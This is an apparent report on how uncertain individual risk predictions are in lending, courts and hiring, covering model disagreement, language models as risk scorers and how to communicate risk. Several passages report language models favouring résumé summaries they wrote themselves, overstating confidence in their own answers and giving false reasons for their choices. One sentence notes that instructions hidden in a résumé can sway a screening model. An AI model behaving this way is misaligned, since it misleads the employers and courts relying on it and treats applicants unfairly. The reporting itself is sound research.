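The spread of p does not affect the result. It also does not affect the decision to detain someone if the harms of a missed offence and a needless detention are fixed. Mossman and Sellke conclude that a court should decide by whether its best estimate is above or below the cut-off, even when the cut-off lies inside the confidence interval.

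The best estimate isn't always the raw proportion. In one of Mossman's jars, none of the first 11 pennies came from Denver, but it would be foolish to sell a ticket for nothing. His method adds half a penny of each kind to the count, which gives a price of about 4 cents. For the jar with nine Denver pennies in nine draws, it gives 95 cents. When data are scarce, the method moves the estimate away from 0 and 100%, and after that adjustment the remaining spread doesn't affect the bet.

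The spread does matter if the lender can find out more. Suppose Ben's bank statements would show whether his risk is 2% or 18%. The lender would then lend only if his risk were 2%, and its expected profit would rise from $100 to half of $820, or $410. It should be willing to pay up to $310 to see the statements. It should pay nothing for more documents on Ana, because none would change her 10%. If a tool reports only 10% for both of them, the lender can't tell which applicant is worth investigating further.

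It also matters when one error would affect many decisions. With 1,000 borrowers like Ana, the lender can expect a profit of about $100,000, typically give or take $85,000 by chance. With 1,000 like Ben, if the model has made the same mistake about all of them, the lender will gain about $820,000 at a 2% risk of default or lose about $620,000 at 18%. A small lender might not survive that loss. It could make 50 such loans first and count the defaults. One default would suggest the risk is 2%, and nine would suggest 18%.

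Disagreement between models also matters to the applicant. Suppose the lender turns down another applicant, Carla, because her estimated risk of default is 12%, just above its break-even point of 11%. Half of the equally accurate models estimate her risk at 9% and half at 15%. The lender acted sensibly on the average. But Carla can fairly complain that a different model would have got her the loan, and ask the lender to look at evidence that the models didn't use.

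### Why a prediction set is no help here

For outcomes measured on a scale, such as job performance, an interval can describe one person's future quite well, as it did for the applicant with the excellent interview.

The equivalent for a yes-or-no outcome is a prediction set, a list of answers that should contain the true one with a stated probability. Suppose a borrower has a 30% risk of default and the lender wants a 90% set. "No default" alone would be right 70% of the time and "default" alone 30% of the time, so the set has to include both. It is then always right, because it rules nothing out.

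Everyone whose risk is between 10% and 90% gets the same useless set, "default or no default." Some methods guarantee a 90% success rate only on average across all borrowers. They can answer "no default" for a person with a 30% risk, but that answer will be wrong for three in ten such people. The probability already expresses uncertainty about the outcome much better than a set does. Any interval that a tool adds should therefore show how uncertain the 30% itself is, based on the limits of the data or disagreement between models.

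### 59,400 models and 100 patients

The standard confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. It assumes that the developers chose the right kind of model, defined every variable correctly and collected their cases in the right place. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much those choices matter in a medical example, the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant.

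The researchers set aside 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven and built models to predict their risk from six facts, such as age and the size of the tumour. They varied the statistical method, how the tumour was measured, how missing values were handled and which hospital supplied the training data, which gave 594 combinations. They used each combination to train one model on each of 100 random samples, for 59,400 models in all, and then repeated the process with larger samples. Most of the training data were synthetic, generated to resemble data from real patients.

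For each of the 100 patients, they recorded the range that contained the middle 95% of the estimates.

| Training patients | Average range, one recipe | Average range, all recipes | Models that contradict the majority, all recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 11% |

The last column shows how often a model's estimate for the average patient would fall on the opposite side of a 10% cut-off for surgery from most models' estimates. More data nearly removed the differences between models built in the same way but barely changed the differences between models built in different ways. With 10,000 training patients, a conventional interval would have made the estimates look about ten times as precise as they were across all the ways of building a model. One patient's estimates spanned almost the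 whole range from 0 to 100%.

These figures overstate how much *equally good* models disagree. The average AUC was about .93, but individual models ranged from .83 to .98, and some were so badly calibrated that using them would have done more harm than good. The 39 points also include differences between hospitals and definitions, which a court or lender can partly avoid by using local data. Barreñada and colleagues think their study probably understates the full uncertainty because they never varied the six facts. They also think harder prediction problems might show more uncertainty, which is plausible for the order in which models rank people. But calibrated tools with an AUC of .65 give most people a probability fairly near the base rate, so two such tools have less room to differ in percentage points.

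### Equal accuracy, different answers

Other researchers have compared only models of nearly equal accuracy, a collection they call a Rashomon set. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) searched for models within 1% of the best one on eight datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people could get the opposite label from at least one of these models. In one case, switching to just one of them would have changed the label for 17% of people.

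In data on violent reoffending from COMPAS, the Florida tool, 72.9% of Black defendants could get conflicting labels, compared with 37.2% of white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) applied the idea to probabilities of re-arrest and found that the estimates could change substantially for 98% of Hispanic people, 49% of white people and 39% of Black people. The most affected group evidently depends on the data and the method, so a developer has to check each tool.

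These are worst-case counts, because one dissenting model is enough for a person to be included. Cooper and colleagues' *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses a measure closer to the typical case, self-consistency, which is the chance that two models trained in the same way on different samples give a person the same label. If 90% of the models flag someone, two random models agree about him 82% of the time (.9² + .1²). If half of them flag him, two random models agree 50% of the time, and his label is effectively random.

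By that measure, a large recent study is fairly reassuring. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They built 78 similarly accurate models and tested them on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. Two models chosen at random gave the same label 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people. For the rest, two models agreed only about 70% of the time. Most of these people were close to the cut-off, where a small change in the score can change the label. Singh and Castillo also required the models to have similar error rates across groups and never to raise a prisoner's risk for making progress, which may have made the models more alike.

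Individual scores look even less stable in university admissions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict whether a selective American university would admit an applicant. They trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years, and kept everything else the same. The models had AUCs of .87 and .88, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants on a scale of 1 to 10. About a fifth got scores at least three points apart.

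The scale somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Each step holds a tenth of the applicants, and the university admitted only 5.4% of them, so people in the lower half must have had similar, very small chances of admission. Moving from 3 to 5 hardly changes an applicant's probability, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell.

### Which model is right

Two models that disagree about a large group can't both be right. Suppose one gives each of 400 defendants a 35% chance of being arrested again, and another gives each of them 55%. If the police later arrest 220 of them, the 55% was correct, and the developer can fix or drop the other model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a procedure for this, which finds groups where good models disagree and edits the predictions if the edit improves accuracy on new data.

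If a tool uses only nine facts, a court with good records can often resolve a disagreement between models by counting the outcomes of similar past cases. This is harder when a model has hundreds of inputs, because perhaps only a dozen past cases resemble the defendant in all the ways that make the models disagree, and that is too few to distinguish a probability of 35% from one of 55%. Some disagreement will therefore remain, and someone will have to choose which probability to use.

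The argument about averages is a reason to take the mean of the good models' estimates. Singh and Castillo object that a mixture of models is harder to explain. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. In their test, an ordinary scoring model wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not reoffend and missed 17% of those who did. Their method wrongly flagged 28% and missed 31%.

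Overall accuracy improved from 65% to 71%, but that is weak evidence for the policy. Most released prisoners don't reoffend, and the training data left out recent releases who hadn't reoffended, so the models probably flagged too many people. Raising one model's cut-off might have improved accuracy about as much. The better argument for the policy is about who should bear the risk when a prediction is uncertain. That argument is strong when being flagged means more time in prison, but weaker when a low score would deny someone help.

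### What a tool could report

A tool's developers can calculate all of this before anyone uses it. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists several measures for a single person, including the prediction range, from the lowest to the highest probability the good models give. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends individual conflict ratios, which measure how far the models disagree about one person. It argues that organisations using a tool should have this information so that they can judge whether an output is reliable enough for their purpose.

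For the 21-year-old, the tool could report that 45% of 400 past defendants with his scores were arrested again, with an interval of 40 to 50% for that rate. It could add that 20 models of nearly equal accuracy estimated his probability at between 36% and 52%, and that 4 of the 20 put him below the court's cut-off. Experiments are needed to find out whether judges make better decisions after seeing such a range, and it might be better for a tool to withhold its most unstable predictions.

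The range means little unless the developers also state how they chose the models. Including models within 5% of the best accuracy, rather than 1%, can widen the range but not narrow it. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* found that the amount of disagreement also changed with the measure used to judge the models, such as AUC or calibration. A vendor that wants its tool to look stable could compare three nearly identical models and truthfully report that they agree. Courts and regulators would therefore have to set the rules for the comparison in advance, including how much less accurate a rival model may be and which choices the developers must vary.

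## Whether language models give usable probabilities about people

Developers fitted most of the tools in the last section to records of what people went on to do. A general-purpose language model can score someone without being fitted to such records. An employer can paste in a résumé, ask how likely the applicant is to do well, and get a number. These numbers often rank people usefully, but they are rarely usable as probabilities until someone has checked them against outcomes and corrected them.

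### From a file to a number

The user's prompt describes the task, includes the person's résumé or record as text, and ends with a question. In the simplest case, the user asks for a number, and the model writes an answer such as "70%" as it would write any other word.

A developer can also calculate a risk from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers. Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the prompt asks whether a borrower will default, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. If the model gives "A" a probability of 36% and "B" 54%, the developer ignores all other tokens and divides 36% by the 90% total, for a default risk of 40%. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare two open models with Jev,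 a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

Or the user can show the model several people and ask who is strongest, which gives a ranking and no probability at all.

These answers are not fitted to outcomes unless someone adds that step. The 40% comes from the model's probability that the next token is "A". That probability depends on the model's training text and its later training to follow instructions, and nobody has compared it with the share of such borrowers who default.

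The way a model is asked for a probability also affects the answer. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested models on American census data. Token probabilities were too uncertain in models without instruction training and overconfident in instruction-trained models. Asking the instruction-trained models to state a number instead improved their calibration but made their ranking of people slightly less accurate.

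### Useful order, wrong percentages

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets. The prompts were "zero-shot", meaning they contained no examples with known answers. GPT-4o ranked cases best, with a median AUC of .82, compared with .72 for GPT-4o-mini.

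Those medians overstate how well the models predict people's futures, because the datasets also cover poisonous mushrooms and varieties of rice. On German credit records, all four models had AUCs between .44 and .50, no better than guessing. They did about as badly at predicting which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

The percentages were worse than the rankings. GPT-4o-mini's stated probabilities typically missed the actual shares by 24 percentage points. On many tasks they were consistently too high or too low, so the ranking of people was roughly right but the probabilities didn't match how common the outcome was. GPT-4o, for example, was good at ranking a bank's customers by whether they would open a savings deposit (AUC .85), but its probabilities were off by 46 points on average. On flight delays, GPT-4o-mini's probabilities were off by only 7 points, but its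 ranking was no better than chance (AUC .48).

The models' predictions near 0 or 100% still tended to be right more often than those near 50%, especially on tasks where the models ranked cases well. A lender could therefore have a person read the file when the score is near 50%, even if the percentage itself is wrong.

A lender that doesn't have outcome data yet can also check how widely the scores spread, since a model that gives everyone nearly the same score is probably bad at the task. Ren and colleagues recommend this check only for screening out poor uses before a proper test. They also found that models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another from the same dataset, so a model that predicts defaults well may still predict late payments poorly.

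GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models can do much better, at least outside the four settings. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted whether large cancer trials would be completed. About 75% of the trials were completed, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%. But DeepSeek gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its squared error was larger than if it had predicted the base rate for every trial.

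Results for individual people are less encouraging. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reports that frontier models gave realistic survival estimates for cancer patients. However, the estimates failed a statistical test of calibration in most combinations of model, cancer type and patient group, and the best models fitted to patient data were generally more accurate. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 overestimated by 33 to 47 percentage points how likely learners were to get the next step of a problem right, and its predictions barely correlated with what the learners did.

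In credit, ordinary fitted models still rank borrowers better than language models do. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave a language model a few labelled examples of credit-card customers, and it reached an AUC of .72, compared with .79 for a random forest, a standard statistical method. Adding the forest's probability to the prompt raised the language model's AUC to .78, no better than the forest alone. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) found a similar gap for small open models, which scored .61 to .67, compared with .73 for a fitted model.

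*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's predictions of reoffending added no predictive power to the facts already on file. The dataset was a hard test because those facts also predicted little.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A recruiter who asks a chatbot how confident it is in its recommendation has reason to distrust the reply. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families a quiz question with a proposed answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models' stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own earlier reply than when the user had supplied the same answer. The difference was under 2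 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen model.

The recruiter could probably reduce the model's overconfidence by pasting the assessment into a new conversation as if someone else had written it. But an applicant's performance next year, unlike the answer to a quiz question, isn't settled yet. Full confidence in the model's reading of her résumé could be justified even if her chance of doing well is only 60%.

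Developers can also use a language model only to explain a probability that another tool calculated. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of 100 simulated estimates of a probability. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. On a scale where 1 means the phrases follow the numbers perfectly, GPT-5.4 scored .96 for likelihood but only .37 for certainty, and the other models did worse on both.

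The models mostly described certainty with middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. An estimate of 45% with a plausible range of 31 to 59% may therefore get the same phrase as one that almost certainly lies between 42 and 48%. Giving the models the summary figures directly didn't help. A different way of measuring certainty raised GPT-5.4's score, but only to .57. If a tool has calculated how uncertain its estimate is, a language model's summary may lose that information.

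### Résumés with a known answer

In hiring, researchers mostly lack outcomes to test against, so they have built pairs of résumés in which the better candidate is known. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated résumés that met exactly the requirements listed in real job advertisements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates whose résumés differed only in wording and in signs of race and gender. The models could choose either candidate or neither.

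| Model | Chose the better résumé, one qualification apart | Chose the better résumé, three apart | Chose neither of two equals (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

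The ranges in the table cover résumés written by two language models. When they failed to choose the better résumé, most models usually chose neither, which takes up a recruiter's time but doesn't put the weaker candidate ahead. Choosing between equally qualified candidates is worse, because it ranks one above the other without a basis. Llama 3.1 8B did this about four times in five. Even GPT-5, which did very well on software jobs, picked one of two equally qualified nurses 16% of the time. Some models gave false reasons for such choices, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

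Many real systems don't allow a tie. When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified candidates, some models chose white men less often than other candidates, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. On real résumés from an online forum, the models chose the better candidate about nine percentage points less often on average.

The wording of a résumé can also change which candidate a model chooses. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed how résumés presented the same evidence of competence. This reversed 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's choices between pairs of candidates and 41% of those made by Mistral-7B, both small, older models.

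*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The study used 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked for judgements in six formats, from a yes or no to a ranking of four candidates. When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second than if it came first. DeepSeek and Nemotron chose it less than half the time when it came first.

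Scores from 0 to 100 responded best to changes in qualifications, but the same score meant different things from different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek, so a score of 65 would usually correspond to a yes from MiniMax and a no from DeepSeek. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time.

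Roy and colleagues advise employers to calibrate a model for each job with a small pilot. They set their cut-offs by comparing a model's scores with its own decisions, and did not study hiring outcomes. They also found that instructions hidden in a résumé could change a model's decision unless the software clearly separated the résumé from its own instructions to the model.

### Résumés that the model wrote itself

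Many applicants now use chatbots to write their résumés, and this can affect the scores too. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés people had written before chatbots were common. Language models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé from its other contents, and each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. The facts about the applicant were the same in both cases.

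The researchers measured bias by subtracting how often a model chose the human-written summary from how often it chose its own. After adjusting for features of the writing, such as length and tone, they found a bias of 67 to 82 percentage points in the larger models. GPT-4o had the highest, at 82 points, so it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time. In simulated hiring rounds, applicants whose summaries were written by the model doing the screening were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries.

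Some of the effect could be a preference for machine-written prose in general rather than self-preference, since GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written the summaries cut its bias from 82 to 61 points. Adding the votes of two much smaller models cut it to 30. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would have cut it to 41, so noise may account for much of the improvement.

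### A match is not a forecast

All these hiring studies test whether a model judges résumés consistently and correctly. Castleman and colleagues count a choice as correct if the chosen résumé has more of the listed qualifications, and they warn that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient. The language-model methods described in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), like Eightfold's and ADP's tools, score a résumé by how well it matches the job's requirements.

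If such a system writes that an applicant is "a strong fit, with five years of relevant experience and proven leadership", that means her résumé matches the job description, which anyone can check by comparing the two. A claim that she will do the job well is a forecast, and the employer can check it only by hiring people like her and seeing how they perform.

An applicant's perfect match to a job description can be a poor predictor of performance if the description asks for the wrong things. Sackett and colleagues estimate that years of experience correlate only .07 with job performance, so correctly verifying that an applicant has five years of experience provides very little information about how well they will work. A model's fluent writing makes this easy to miss, because a paragraph of specific and accurate reasons reads like evidence of future performance.

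Suppose an employer hires 100 people whom the model called a "strong fit" and 100 whom it called a "moderate fit", and 62 of the first group and 58 of the second do well. The labels may all describe the résumés accurately, but a "strong fit" has a 62% chance of success, barely better than a "moderate fit". The employer knows these percentages from its own records and could not have got them from the model.

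### Fitting the scores to outcomes

A retailer that wants to report each applicant's chance of staying a year can convert a language model's scores into probabilities. It should first fix the model version, the prompt and the way it reads the score, since changing any of these can change the scores. It then stores the scores of the people it hires, waits a year, and fits a calibration curve to the scores and outcomes, for example by Platt scaling. Finally, it tests the curve on people hired later. The curve still describes only the kind of people the retailer hires, because it has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected (the selective labels problem).

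Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, show how much the curve can help. Their small open model ranked patients very well by risk of dying in hospital, but its predicted risk averaged 31%, when only 2.6% died. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each outcome.

| Outcome | AUC, before and after | Average error in the probabilities, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | .93 | 29 points | 1 point |
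| Readmission within 30 days | .67 | 27 points | 2 points |
| Stay longer than a week | .69 | 19 points | 3 points |

A curve fitted to 50 patients with known outcomes cut the error for deaths to about 3 points, although 50 such patients would include only about one death. That is enough to show that deaths are rare, but it shows hardly anything about how much riskier the high-scoring patients are. If few of the retailer's new employees leave within a year, the retailer will need known outcomes for many more than 50 of them.

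A correction curve fitted to one task may not work for another. When the researchers fitted one to a set of medical exam questions and applied it to a set of diagnostic cases, the error rose from 7 to 11 points. The retailer can't assume that a curve fitted to predictions of whether someone will stay a year will also work for predictions of sales figures.

Testing on later cases shows whether the curve stays accurate as applicants change, including in how they write their résumés. It also guards against a problem specific to language models, whose training data may include the outcomes of old cases. A model trained on news reports of a defendant's re-arrest could "predict" it perfectly and still be no use for the next defendant.

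Prompts can also include cases with known outcomes as examples. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated cases with exact, calculable probabilities, including companies at risk of default. For each prediction, 16 models received 25 cases with known outcomes, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true default probabilities. In a separate test with Jev, more examples made its estimates of default risk more accurate.

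Anyone with enough outcomes to fit a curve should also try an ordinary statistical model. In the credit studies, the ordinary model ranked borrowers better than the language model did. But in the hospital data, statistical models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 patients with known outcomes to match the language model on most tasks, and they didn't match it at predicting deaths even with 1,000. A language model may therefore be the better choice when records are scarce.

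If nobody has recorded outcomes, there is no data for fitting or testing probabilities, so the tool should not state one. It can still report that an applicant meets six of the eight listed requirements and point to the lines in her résumé that show it.

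## How to word and display an uncertain prediction

A screening tool could describe the same man as "high risk", "31%", "31 of 100 people with this score" or "three times the usual rate", but people draw different conclusions from these descriptions. In experiments, members of the public reacted most strongly to labels and tended to overestimate risk most when they had no number. Court professionals mostly made the same decisions regardless of the format, though they disagreed widely about what a label meant. The evidence favours giving a number and the group it comes from, and using a label, if at all, only beside that number.

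### One score in three formats

Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises the clearest comparison, a study by Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014). The researchers gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a description of a sexual offender and his score on the Static-99R, a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. The score was either 1, which is low, or 6, which is high. Each person read an explanation of the score in one of three formats.

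| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 | Difference in how risky readers thought he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Low" risk | "High" risk | Clear |
| Relative risk | Three-quarters of the typical sex offender's rate | 2.91 times that rate | Small |
| Rate | 9.4% rearrested for a sexual offence within five years | 31.2% | Almost none |

Only the label led people to rate the high scorer as significantly riskier than the low scorer. The label also made the high scorer seem more dangerous than the other two formats did.

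The difference between 9% and 31% probably had so little effect because people had already made up their minds. Whatever they read, 95% of them said the man would commit another sexual offence within five years. Jurors may hold weaker beliefs about missed court dates or unpaid loans, so numbers could influence them more in those cases.

Relative risk did worst at conveying whether the man was more or less likely than other offenders to reoffend. Almost 80% of the people who read that his rate was three-quarters of the typical offender's said he was *more* likely to reoffend. Readers also have to supply the typical rate themselves. "2.91 times" means about 15% if that rate is 5%, but 58% if it is 20%.

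A juror who hears only the label "high" also can't tell which rate the expert has in mind, because the label fits both 31.2% and 14.7%. The 31.2% came from a comparison group of especially high-risk men. The 14.7% is the rate for a score of 6 in the group that the tool's workbook recommends for most evaluations.

### What the public does with a label or a number

Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, simulated a hearing about whether to commit a man as a sexually violent predator. They gave mock jurors either a label or a number for his risk, at one of four levels. Higher risk led to more commitments only when the jurors got labels. The jurors overestimated reoffending in general, and did so most when a label described a higher risk. They also treated the four levels more or less as "low" and "high". A vendor that adds a fifth category to its scale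 may therefore not improve jurors' understanding.

A label alone also inflated estimates in a study of 155 people who had served on criminal juries (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019, *Communicating violence risk during testimony*). They listened to a psychologist's testimony about a defendant's risk of violence. Those who heard only that he was a "medium" risk greatly overestimated how likely he was to be violent, as did those who heard only which interventions he needed. People who heard a probability, including those who also heard the label and the list of interventions, gave lower estimates that were mostly in line with the expert's.

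That last result suggests that courts that won't give up their labels can prevent most of the exaggeration by putting a number beside the label. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* also tested adding a bar chart and a medical example to explain base rates, but neither helped. All the versions with a number already mentioned the rate of violence in the general population. None of the formats changed the sentence people chose or whether they would release the man, possibly because the crime was so serious.

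When the former jurors were asked about a period that the expert hadn't covered, they overestimated the risk whatever format they had heard, including numbers. A judge deciding on a release of about six months therefore needs a six-month figure. If she is given a two-year figure, she has to convert it herself and will probably guess too high.

*Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019) reports less encouraging results. Its 103 former jurors also rated the risk lowest when they heard numbers, but they overestimated it in every format. Their estimates ranged from about 40% to 62%, while the expert's were 17% over seven years and 31% over ten. A second group of 199 people, mostly undergraduates, heard the numbers explained in various ways and still overestimated the risk, though by slightly less.

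### What court staff read into a label

*What's Risk Got to Do With It* (McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2023) asked 309 people who work in American juvenile courts how they interpret the risk labels used in their work. About four-fifths were probation officers and 15% were judges or magistrates. They read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault, whose risk was given only as a label. They then estimated the chance that he would commit another crime in the following year, and what each label meant for young people in general.

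| Label | Average estimate for Michael | Lowest and highest estimates | Average for any youth with this label | Average for violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 0% and 50% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 5% and 80% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 0% and 81% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 55% | 30% and 91% | 73% | 57% |

The averages rise in the right order, but the labels otherwise communicate risk poorly. One respondent thought "low" meant no chance of another crime, while a second thought it meant an even chance. "Very high" meant 55% for Michael but 73% for a youth with no description. Probation staff also associated every label with a higher risk of violence than judges did, so an officer who writes "high" in a report may mean a greater risk than the judge understands.

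These estimates can't be marked right or wrong because there are no published figures for the right answer to each label. Some respondents didn't know that. Of the 33 who said their local tool reported a percentage, 18 worked in states whose tools have no such data.

These differences could matter to a boy like Michael. Respondents who gave higher estimates were more likely to favour sending him to a residential facility, although the label itself didn't directly predict that choice. McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 other people who failed questions about what they had read, including 123 who got the risk level wrong or skipped it. Many of those 123 had read "very high" and may have remembered it as "high".

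Hiring labels are equally open to interpretation. An "excellent match" or a grade of A has no agreed probability, and a recruiter who reads it as a 90% chance of success can't check that figure against anything on the page.

### When professionals get the number

When a tool gives a number, professionals don't have to guess what it found, but they don't simply adopt that number. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission tested this before introducing a risk scale. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, sent summaries of six real cases to judges, prosecutors, public defenders and probation officers, and 200 of them completed the survey. Respondents estimated the chance that the offender would be arrested within three years, saw the arrest rate for people with the same score, and estimated again.

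| Case | Rate for the offender's score | Average estimate before seeing it | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, case 2 | 26% | 64% | 50% |
| Theft, case 1 | 26% | 35% | 31% |
| Drugs, case 1 | 33% | 48% | 45% |
| Burglary, case 2 | 47% | 64% | 61% |
| Burglary, case 1 | 69% | 72% | 74% |
| Theft, case 2 | 69% | 76% | 77% |

In the four cases with lower rates, the estimates moved only 15 to 39% of the way towards the stated rate. In the other two, they hardly moved. Respondents changed their estimate less than half the time. They may sometimes have been right to adjust so little, since the summaries described jobs, families and drug use, which the scale leaves out. But their average estimate stayed above the stated rate in all six cases, which would be right only if all six offenders were riskier than other people with their scores.

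How the researchers displayed the information made little difference to respondents' estimates. Estimates did not detectably differ between respondents who saw only the total score, those who also saw the factors that had added points, and those who saw the full scale. Half of the versions showed the arrest rates in a table and half in a bar graph. This mattered only for the two burglaries, where estimates were higher with the graph in one case and lower in the other.

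Respondents nevertheless clearly liked the full scale best and ranked the graph above the table. But a vendor can't cite users' preference for a display as evidence that they understand it better. A separate reason to show the full scale is that a defence lawyer can use it to find a mistake in her client's record.

### "10%" or "1 in 10", success or failure

Two small changes of wording have affected people's responses in some studies but not in others. Ruback and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which "1 in 10" made a risk seem greater than "10%" did, probably because people find it easier to picture one actual person. They also cite a 2011 study in which people were more willing to commit someone described as "26 percent likely to be violent" than someone described as "74 percent likely to be nonviolent", though the two descriptions are equivalent.

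A larger test on court professionals found neither effect. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* (2023), Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues gave 246 judges, magistrates, prosecutors and pretrial staff a paragraph about a man charged with stealing from a pawn shop. His risk was either low or high, and it was stated as a percentage or a frequency and as a chance of success or of failure. Neither the format nor the framing changed whether participants recommended release with or without conditions.

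The man's race did affect the recommendations. Respondents were more likely to recommend conditions for a white man at the high risk level than at the low one, but most recommended conditions for a Black man at either level. A clearer percentage can't help a low-risk defendant if the reader ignores it.

The study found no effect of wording, but with about 120 people on each side of a comparison, it could have missed a small one. The choice was also between release with and without conditions, so the result may not hold for the more serious decision of whether to lock someone up. In the Policy Research podcast *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don't Add Up* (2023), Zottola warns against drawing a firm conclusion from one study. She still prefers to state the chance of success, because the organisation that helps courts run the PSA recommends it and because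 it may reduce the stigma of being charged.

Giving only the chance of success can hide a large relative difference in risk when the bad outcome is rare. In Bernalillo County, about 91% of defendants with the violence flag faced no new violent charge, compared with 96% of those without it. The groups look almost the same in those figures, yet the flagged group's risk of a new violent charge was more than twice as high, at 9% compared with 4%. Both impressions are fair, so a report should give both the chance of success and the chance of failure. That recommendation is a judgement, since these experiments compared the two wordings with each other and didn't test them together.

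The choice between a percentage and a frequency also has to rest mainly on reasoning. A frequency such as "12 of 100 people with this score" has the advantage of naming the group. Using 100 as the denominator throughout also helps, because 9 in 100 and 4 in 100 are easier to compare than 1 in 11 and 1 in 25.

### Ranges, intervals and plots

If a 40% estimate is uncertain, a tool could report a range of 30 to 50% instead. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye tested this in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (2025) with 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers across the United States. Each read about a case with either a single probability (30%, 40% or 50%) or a range of 30 to 50%. The range made no difference to their release decisions. Respondents interpreted the figure subjectively or applied their own criteria, and the researchers conclude that these professionals need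 more training.

This result is roughly what a rational judge would produce, even if it looks disappointing. When the stakes are fixed, only the average matters, as with the lender's two applicants, and the average of 30 to 50% is about 40%. A better test would let judges request more information, which is where a range should help, and measure whether judges who saw a range asked for more information more often.

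Showing uncertainty can make users less confident. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found this in a small test of staffing forecasts, although earlier studies of prediction intervals had found the opposite. Participants' confidence was unrelated to how well they did the task, so a developer who drops the interval because users feel surer without it may be preserving unwarranted confidence.

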